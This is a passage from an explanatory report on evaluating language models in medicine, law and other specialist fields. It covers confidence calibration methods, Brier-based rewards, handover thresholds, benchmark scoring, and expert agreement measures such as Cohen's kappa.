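new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

The developer chooses a and b to fit the marked answers. With a = 4 and b = −2.4, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.80, and 0.55 becomes 0.45.

Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, without assuming a fixed curve, but a higher original confidence never maps to a lower new one. Suppose 40 answers at 0.70 confidence are 65% correct and 60 answers at 0.80 are 60% correct. The method then pools the two groups and gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.62.

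Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested both methods on questions about medical images. They fitted each correction on some questions and tested it on others. The table shows the average ECE of stated confidence for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Original ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
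|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, such as yes or no | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

Both corrections did much better than changing the prompt. The best prompt for stated confidence lowered ECE on open questions only to 0.356. But with equal numbers of answers in each group, the error after either correction was still about 0.10. Some of that may be noise from small groups, but the figures in the table probably make the corrections look somewhat better than they are.

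As expected, the corrections left AUROC almost unchanged. To improve it, Byun and colleagues added a second signal, h, which estimates how likely the model's answer is to be made up. It is calculated from repeated answers to the original image and a slightly altered copy. The new confidence is the same S-shaped function of a × c + b × h + d, where d is another fitted constant. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions from 0.71 to 0.77. The added signal requires 20 extra answers per question, whereas the basic corrections require almost no extra computation.

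Recalibration also helps little if nobody changes the rules that depend on the confidence scores. In the invented medical example from the first section, it would change 0.95 to 0.75 and 0.60 to 0.50, which would lower the ECE from 0.18 to zero. But a doctor who checks only answers below 0.7 would check the same 200 answers and miss the same 200 errors as before.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

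A developer can also train the model itself to give better confidence figures. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked models each training question several times and took the most common answer. They measured how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, then fine-tuned the models to give the common answer with that rate as the stated confidence. For example, if answers that appeared in 80% of attempts were right only 60% of the time, the model would learn to state a confidence of about 0.60.

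On school mathematics problems, this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed across the tests, as expected when a model learns from its own usual answers, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in calibration.

Models that learned to rate single answers did not reliably get better at saying which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training them on both tasks together improved them more broadly.

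### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues instead changed the reward in reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

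Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then

p − [p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²]

The expression in square brackets is the expected Brier penalty, which, as shown earlier, equals p × (1 − p) + (c − p)². Subtracting it from p gives

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The squared gap is never negative, so the model maximizes its expected reward by setting c equal to p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so more accurate answers still receive more reward on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

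Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it would not do so with every proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the logarithmic one used in pre-training, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model reported exactly 50% confidence. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would score higher, at 0.

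On questions like those used in training, the model trained with the Brier-based reward had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward. Its AUROC was higher (0.69 against 0.50), and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. This was a large improvement, but the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

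The same reward worked less well in the experiment on stated confidence described in the second section. It lowered ECE without improving AUROC, because the model rarely produced low confidence values. That model had already been through post-training, while Damani and colleagues started from a base model, which may have varied its confidence more.

Ma and colleagues also found that the Brier-based reward led to lower accuracy on some tests. On AIME24, accuracy was 32.8% with the Brier-based reward and 40.0% with the right-or-wrong reward. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, and across five mathematics tests the difference was less than one percentage point when both models had to state their confidence. On one programming test, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

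Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make it more accurate also tend to make it more confident. The shape of the Brier-based reward may contribute too. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability of being correct, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. The right-or-wrong reward adds 0.1 in both cases. The Brier-based reward therefore gives less reward than the right-or-wrong one for progress on hard questions, which are common in mathematics competitions.

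To solve this, they reward the two parts of the output separately. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends on whether the answer is right. The reward for the confidence figure is higher the closer it is to a target that combines the result of that attempt with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. Across the five tests, this method gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128.

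### Why the marked examples must come from the field

Recalibration depends on how often the model is right at each level of confidence, which varies with the questions. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 75% of the time on general medical questions, a developer can lower that confidence to 0.75. The model will still be overconfident by 0.25 in a specialty where such answers are right only half the time. Its confidence is the same in both cases, so the developer needs marked answers from each specialty to discover the difference.

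Experiments confirm that calibration transfers poorly between kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question, and its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task, it gave low probabilities for almost every answer and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Training on examples from several tasks, including story completion, lowered the score to 0.108.

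Damani and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a separate model to judge the first model's answers. The judging model's ECE was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on the other sets. Steyvers and colleagues' training did improve stated confidence on medical and legal questions, which it had not covered, but less than it did on the subjects it had covered.

Corrections transfer better between similar sets of questions. When Byun and colleagues fitted their two-signal correction on one of three collections of medical images and tested it on the others, it made little difference which collection they used for fitting. About 100 to 200 marked answers were enough for most of the benefit. That is far fewer than the thousands of judgements that expert training can require, but a developer who wants a separate correction for each specialty needs 100 to 200 marked answers in each one.

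A doctor may prefer answer A to answer B when both are right or both are wrong, so experts' preferences don't show how often a model's confident answers are correct. A developer who already pays specialists to compare answers can also ask them whether the preferred one is right.

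## What does accuracy in a domain show, and when should a model hand over to an expert?

Domain accuracy is easy to calculate once someone has marked a model's answers. But a score of 75% can be good on one test and poor on another, and it doesn't show which answers an expert should check.

### Multiple choice, short answers and professional work

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to mark because a program only has to compare letters, but guessing earns points. If a model knows some answers and picks at random among k options for the rest, the share it knows is

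(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 70% on four-option questions therefore means that the model answered 60% of them without guessing. The correction matters most when there are few options. In Keng and Sun's medical jargon tests, it lowers the general model's score from 76.1% to 70% on five-option questions, but from 58.8% to 18% on yes-or-no questions, where the medical model's score falls from 53.1% to 6%. The formula is rough, because a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, rather than a quarter of the time as the formula assumes.

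Short-answer tests make lucky guesses rare. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and business. A language model sorts the responses into four categories. For example, one question asks for the heat content of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The questions ask only for short facts, such as names, dates and numbers, so that marking is reliable, but this excludes most of what specialists use their judgement for.

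Tests of professional work grade a finished product, such as a legal memo, against a rubric. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, also runs a legal test with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination (a serious made-up claim).

That rule treats some errors as much worse than others, whereas plain accuracy counts a wrong date and a tenfold overdose equally. Specialists can also assign a penalty to each error. Suppose two models each give 200 answers. The first makes 20 minor errors, with a penalty of 1 point each. The second makes seven minor errors and three dangerous ones, which carry 10 points each. The second model is more accurate, but its penalties total 37 points, compared with 20 for the first.

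A model may also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a data-analysis test correctly five times out of five, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy on a single attempt could be between 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right, and about 91%, if every question has the same chance of success (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625).

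### Leaked, reordered and reworded questions

Published test questions may have leaked into a model's training data. Test makers can check for this by keeping some questions private. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The models therefore gained no visible advantage from the public questions on average, though a few could have benefited without noticeably changing the average.

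Another solution is to keep making new questions. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) turns sentences from research papers into tests by cutting them off before a technical term. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the model should predict "Replay". This avoids leaks only if the papers are newer than the model's training data. It also tests familiarity with a field's language more than the ability to apply the field's knowledge.

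Sharma and colleagues also show that option order can affect multiple-choice results. On MMLU, shuffling the options or always putting the right answer under the same letter changed which models ranked highest. A developer can reduce this problem by asking each question with the options in several orders and averaging the results.

A specialist can change a question in two ways to show whether a model uses the facts or only matches familiar wording. The first is to reword the question without changing any facts, which should leave the model's answer the same. The second is to change one decisive fact, such as a patient's age or the date of a contract, which should change the answer. If the answer stays the same after the second change, the model may have memorised the original question.

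### How large an improvement has to be

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 specialist questions right, an accuracy of 80%. If those questions are a random sample of the ones it might face, the 95% interval extends either side of that figure by

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

The model's true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

After expert training, the model gets 172 of the same questions right, or 86%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a z-score of 1.6, too low to rule out chance by the usual standard of about 2. But both versions answered the same questions, so a paired test is more sensitive. McNemar's test uses only the questions where the two versions differ. If training fixed 24 answers and broke 12, then

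z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = (24 − 12) / √36 = 2.0

If training had no effect, each of the 36 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for such small numbers, gives 6.5%. The evidence for a real improvement is therefore borderline, even though a gain of six percentage points may seem large.

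The same improvement could come from 36 fixes and 24 breaks, which would give a z-score of only 1.5. Developers should report the number of fixes and the number of breaks, partly because newly broken answers can mislead people who have learned to trust the model on those questions.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but test writers often base several on the same document or patient. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) uses a Chinese test whose general-knowledge part has 96,922 questions. Allowing for shared sources made the standard error more than four times as large, so those questions give about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. If a small specialist test has 200 questions about only 50 patients, and the model gets all four questions about each patient either right or wrong, the interval widens from 5.5 to 11 points either side.

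### Results in medicine, law and finance

Yan and Guo trained small open models on 13 million Chinese examples from general knowledge, medicine, law and finance. Each question has 2 to 16 options. The table compares two of their models with the same 2-billion-parameter model before this training, and with three specialist models that another team trained, one each for medicine, law and finance.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Finance |
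|---|---|---|---|
| 2B model before training | 53.9% | 31.5% | 38.1% |
| 2B model after training on all fields | 89.5% | 68.7% | 76.5% |
| 4B model after training on all fields | 91.2% | 77.2% | 83.6% |
| Separate specialist models | 87.7% | 60.1% | 64.7% |

The improvement from training is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from learning the test's format. Differences in prompts may also have contributed, because the scores in the first and last rows come from the other team's tests.

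The table doesn't show that training on all fields at once is better than specialising, because the specialist models had only about 322 million parameters and a different design. Model size clearly mattered in law, where the 4B model was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the 2B model after training on the same examples. In medicine, which had 125 times as many training examples as law, the difference was only 1.7 points.

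A single overall score would hide much of this. The 4B model got 86% of all the questions right, but about two-thirds of the questions were medical. With the four fields weighted equally, its average was 82%.

### Do specialist models beat general ones?

Keng and Sun's comparison is a fairer test of specialising, because their medical model started out as a general one. On the yes-or-no questions, the general model was right and the medical one wrong 368 times, while the reverse happened 197 times. McNemar's test gives a z-score of 7.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. However, the comparison covers only one medical model and one narrow task.

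Ordinary post-training can also reduce specialist knowledge. Sharma and colleagues compared base and chat versions of six model families on material from artificial intelligence, physics, biology and economics. The chat versions were generally worse at predicting technical terms, although the difference varied widely between models and fields. The test itself may explain part of the difference, since chat training teaches models to answer questions instead of continuing sentences.

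There is evidence on the other side too. OpenAI says that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, scored higher than the general model on the legal test that gives no credit for work with a material hallucination. But "configured" might mean different instructions or tools, so the result doesn't show that extra training made the difference. Training on physician-checked rubrics did raise a small model's HealthBench score, as described in the first section, but that score measures how well answers meet physicians' criteria, which cover more than accuracy.

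Specialist training can help, but a model labelled medical or legal won't necessarily give better answers than a general one. Many specialist models are built on older or smaller general models, so a hospital or law firm should compare them with the best general model available now, using questions from its own work.

### When the model should answer

Even a very accurate model will get some questions wrong, and it may be better to pass those to an expert. The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs c points, and handing over earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

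p − c × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 4, the model should answer only if p is above 0.8.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the worked example from the second section, the model gave 50 answers with confidence 0.95, but only 40 were correct. At that confidence, the expected score was 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 points per answer, or 37.5 points in total. The actual accuracy was 0.80, so the average score was 0.80 − 4 × 0.20 = 0 points per answer, and the total was also 0.

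The invented medical model from the first section does worse. After expert training, it gave 800 answers with 0.95 confidence; 600 were right and 200 were wrong. Under this rule, it would lose 200 points by answering them, even though training had raised its accuracy.

Handing over doesn't always earn zero, because experts make mistakes and their time costs money. If an expert is right with probability q and asking costs h points, handing over earns q − c × (1 − q) − h. The model should then answer when

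p > q − h / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 4 points, consulting the expert loses half a point and the expert is right 95% of the time, the threshold for handing over is 0.85. The threshold is lower if the expert is less reliable or the deduction for consulting is larger.

### Accuracy–coverage curves

An accuracy–coverage curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as it answers more of the questions. The developer ranks the answers by confidence and calculates accuracy for the most confident 50%, 80% and so on. This percentage is the coverage. These are Yan and Guo's results for the 4B model, with the score it would get if it lost 4 points for each error.

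| Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 49 |
| 80% | 94.7% | 59 |
| 90% | 90.7% | 48 |
| 100% | 86.0% | 30 |

The 0.8 threshold has to apply to the least confident answers the model gives, because average accuracy includes many easy questions that it would have answered anyway. At 90% coverage, average accuracy is well above 0.8, but only 59% of the answers added by raising coverage from 80% to 90% are right, and adding them lowers the score by about 11 points.

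The right cut-off also varies by field. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the 4B model's error rate was 1.1% in medicine, 4.3% in finance and 7.6% in law. A cut-off chosen from the combined results would mostly reflect medicine and could let through too many legal errors.

These curves measure how well a model ranks its answers, so a model with a higher calibration error can still do better on them. The 4B model's overall expected calibration error was 1.0%, compared with 0.3% for the 0.8B version. But at 80% coverage, the 4B model was right 94.7% of the time and the 0.8B model 92.5%. The 4B model was more accurate to begin with, but it also ranked its answers better after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

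### Scores that penalise guessing

Most benchmarks create an incentive to guess, which subtracting points for errors can remove. On a four-option test with a penalty of one-third of a point, random guessing scores zero on average, since 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. With a higher penalty, a model should decline to answer more often.

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

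With this penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025 with 13 points. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 54 on a revised version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

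Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. On the newer version of the test, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

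The rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Its rate is 50% (200 of 400). If training turns 100 of the refusals into correct answers, the rate rises to 67% (200 of 300), although the model makes no more errors. A low rate doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model can get a rate of zero by declining everything. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

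Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the newer version, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that about 59% of its responses were right and 5% wrong. Fable leads by 68 to 59 if there is no penalty, but Carbon leads by 54 to 46 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 4, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable −20, assuming that neither changed how often it answered.

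That assumption matters because the prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, doesn't state the penalty. It says only that admitting you don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Given that instruction, one model might answer once it is 50% sure, and another only once it is 90% sure. A difference in their hallucination rates may therefore come from these thresholds as well as from how well each model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't.

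### Models that ask for help at a loss

A model could decide for itself when to hand over to an expert, but many models estimate their own accuracy poorly. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' estimates of their accuracy in 20 academic subjects with their actual results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right about 93% of the time, but its estimates were 68 percentage points too low on average. Qwen2.5-7B was right 61% of the time, and its estimates were 25 points too high. GPT-5.5's estimates were much closer, at 6 points too low. All 18 models could correctly repeat their accuracy figures when the researchers supplied them, so a developer could measure a model's accuracy in each field and give it the results.

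Models don't necessarily act sensibly on such figures. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing. The model could consult an expert, and the prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for asking. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less. Answering alone could never score below zero, so asking was always a mistake, yet the models asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

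The models sensibly asked the expert more often when they were less confident, but they mostly ignored the expert's stated accuracy. When asking carried no penalty, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have made them ask 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual change ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Adding a small penalty for waiting made four of the models ask more often, when it should have made them ask less.

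All seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to work out whether asking or answering would score more, they chose correctly in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Giving them both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. But in a separate test of three models on science questions, adding a table of scores to the prompt made the models' own answers less accurate.

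Fine-tuning reduced the points lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions with similar costs. It also made the models less consistent across situations where asking had the same expected score, so they had not simply learned the rule.

Having a separate program decide when to hand over is more reliable. You et al. had eight models answer 2,000 trivia questions, with a larger model as the expert, and used a simple program to choose the model or the expert, whichever had the higher expected score. With the answers held fixed, the program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in the particular answer. Stated confidence therefore added nothing to these handovers, even after calibration, and a developer should check that it improves handovers before collecting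 it.

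## What does an expert's approval measure, and how far do experts agree?

To apply the handover rules in the previous section, someone has to decide whether an answer is right. When there is no answer key, that person is usually another expert.

### Accepting, rating and choosing

Experts can accept or reject an answer, rate it on a scale, or choose between two answers without knowing who wrote them.

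Accepting or rejecting a draft is closest to what professionals do at work, where a draft either goes out or doesn't. But the acceptance rate depends on how strict each expert is, and it doesn't show how good the accepted drafts are. If all of a model's drafts improve from barely acceptable to excellent, the rate stays at 100%.

Ratings do capture that improvement, but two doctors may rate the same answer differently, and averages can hide serious failures. A model that gets 5 out of 5 for 90% of its answers and 1 for the rest averages 4.6. That beats a model that gets 4 for every answer, although a tenth of the first model's answers may be dangerous.

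Experts who choose between two answers don't need to use a rating scale in the same way, and their choices can reveal small differences in quality. However, they may choose a bad answer because the other is worse, or reject a good one because the other is excellent. The win rate also depends on the rival, so a developer can't compare it with a win rate against a different rival.

Whichever method they use, experts can only judge what they notice. If a doctor overlooks a wrong dose, the answer may still be accepted, get a 5 or win its comparison.

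### GDPval's blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals in 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI publicly released 220 of them, five for each occupation. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a report or a slide deck, and often comes with reference files. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

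Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including the professional's and the models'. A comparison took over an hour on average. The first time an expert graded a particular task, it took 109 minutes, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the work. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which meant 1,980 comparisons per model and at least roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

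Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts judging its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Because this figure counts ties as successes, work of equal quality would score more than 50%. For example, if 10% of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, both would have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. Claude therefore fell short of matching the professionals by more than the 2.4 percentage points between 47.6% and 50%.

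The experts also explained their choices, and the researchers grouped the explanations by main reason. Models lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently promised files they didn't deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. Patwardhan and colleagues originally reported that GPT-5's particular strength was accuracy, but in a later version of the paper they said it was following instructions. Each judgement could have only one main reason, so the results don't show how much presentation contributed when experts also cared about substance.

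When GPT-5's work lost to a professional's, it was usually still usable. The researchers asked other experts to assess these losses, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the remaining 48% or so, the work was usable but weaker. If a model lost 60 of 100 comparisons and the same proportions applied, about 17 pieces of its work would be unfit for use, assuming that everything that won or tied was usable.

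The comparisons were not completely blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts may therefore have recognised some of the AI work and judged it more harshly or generously.

### Newer results and who graded them

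GDPval scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal second version of GDPval, which uses longer, more complex projects.

The GPT-5.5 figures are comparable with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% only if experts graded them too. OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other. The scores on the second version come from different tasks, so they aren't comparable with the GPT-5.5 figures or the 47.6%.

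GDPval-AA v2 is another separate test, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks. It gives models Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results, as in chess. GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, its expected score against GPT-5.6 Sol would be

1 / (1 + 10^(45/400)) = 0.44

with a tie counting as half a win. This doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

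Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. One system was the drafting tool in Epic, a widely used medical records program. The other two were the hospital's own, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| System | Average quality, out of 5 | Average editing effort, from 1 (none) to 4 (major) |
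|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Hospital system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Hospital system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

Clinicians thought that about 70% of the hospital systems' drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The systems also differed in their instructions and possibly in the patient information they received, so the results don't show which language model is best.

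Even the highly rated systems made clinical errors. In one prostate cancer case, all three recommended a PSA blood test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. The Gemini system mentioned a medication that was not in one patient's chart and told another patient to fast before a PSA test. The researchers did not check every draft for errors, so nobody knows how common errors were or whether the higher-rated systems made fewer.

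### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If experts disagree about an answer, whether it is approved depends partly on who reviews it. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two experts give the same verdict, but this share can be high even when they agree little more often than they would by chance.

| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
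| First doctor approves | 67 | 13 |
| First doctor rejects | 13 | 7 |

Each doctor approves 80 answers, and they agree on 67 + 7 = 74. If they gave their verdicts at random but kept the same approval rates, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieve:

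κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is so low because the second doctor rejects only seven of the 20 answers that the first rejects, when chance alone would give four.

Kappa also depends on how often the experts approve answers. If each doctor approved half of the answers and they still agreed on 74%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.48. Physicians rated 99.6% of the ChatGPT for Clinicians responses in the first section safe and accurate. Two physicians who each approved that share at random would agree on 99.2% of responses, even though they would almost never reject the same ones. Reports of kappa should therefore include the approval rates.

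For ratings on a scale, researchers use a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the average weighted kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.53 for overall quality, 0.61 for empathy and only 0.25 for correctness. The low agreement on correctness is worrying, though the clinicians' ratings often differed by only one point. If almost every draft gets a 4 or a 5, chance agreement is high and small differences can lower kappa sharply.

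Experts agree much more when the question is narrow. In *MKA* (2026), three specialists checked professional work against objective criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct or a required field was present. They were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria, and pairs agreed 99.8% of the time on average.

GDPval's experts, who judged whole pieces of work, scored 71% on a similar measure of agreement. It gives half credit when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie, so experts choosing at random among the model, the professional and a tie would score 56%. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from the professional's. As models get closer to professional quality, experts may disagree more about which work is better.

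### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements of models' responses in health conversations, made by 186 of the physicians who worked on HealthBench. Each judgement records whether one physician thought a response met a particular criterion. The judgements cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one response checked against one criterion.

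Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of cases and disagreed with each other in 22.5%. At that approval rate, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.36. Low agreement isn't unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of an American manual of psychiatric diagnoses in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of their disagreement. They accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for another 15.8% of the variance. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

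That unexplained 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality that both physicians recognised, because the calculation has no separate term for the response. For yes-or-no marks, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement probably accounts for around 60% of the total variance.

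Missing information was one identifiable cause. For 8,526 cases, a separate group process among physicians had classified the uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Disputed cases |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording raised the probability of a dispute from 13.2% to 28.0%, making the odds about 2.55 times as high. Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unclear. But if a question about a drug doesn't mention whether the patient is pregnant, one physician may accept a general answer while another thinks the model should have asked.

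Supplying the missing facts would leave most disputes unresolved, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also examined whether the medical specialty, the wording of the criteria or the text of the conversations could explain it. Their best prediction of disputes from such features had an AUROC of 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

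Some physicians may also contradict their own earlier judgments. When pathologists in an earlier study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas examined the same breast biopsies twice, they repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

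### How disagreement limits a score

Suppose that every answer has a correct verdict, either approve or reject, and that each expert gives it with probability a. If experts make errors independently and are equally likely to make either kind, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, when experts are right more often than not, gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

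With 71% agreement, the probability a that an expert gives the correct verdict is (1 + √0.42) / 2, or about 0.82. Even a perfect grader would therefore match a single expert's verdict only about 82% of the time. This is higher than the 71% agreement between experts because only one side of the comparison makes mistakes. So an automated grader could agree with an expert more often than another expert does, and this wouldn't mean the calculation was wrong.

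The same errors limit the scores of the models being judged. Imagine a model whose work is always better than the professional's. These experts would still choose the professional's work 18% of the time, so the model's win rate would be 82%. More generally, if the model's work is better in a share w of comparisons, its expected win rate is

0.82 × w + 0.18 × (1 − w)

This brings every score closer to 50%. If one model were better than the professional in 60% of comparisons and another in 80%, their win rates would be about 56% and 69%, so the 20-point difference between them would shrink to 13.

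These figures only illustrate the effect, since GDPval allows ties and its 71% agreement figure gives partial credit for them. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% is above the supposed limit of 82%. Counting ties as successes could explain this, and experts probably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly better. If experts share mistakes instead of making them independently, they agree more often and seem more accurate than they are.

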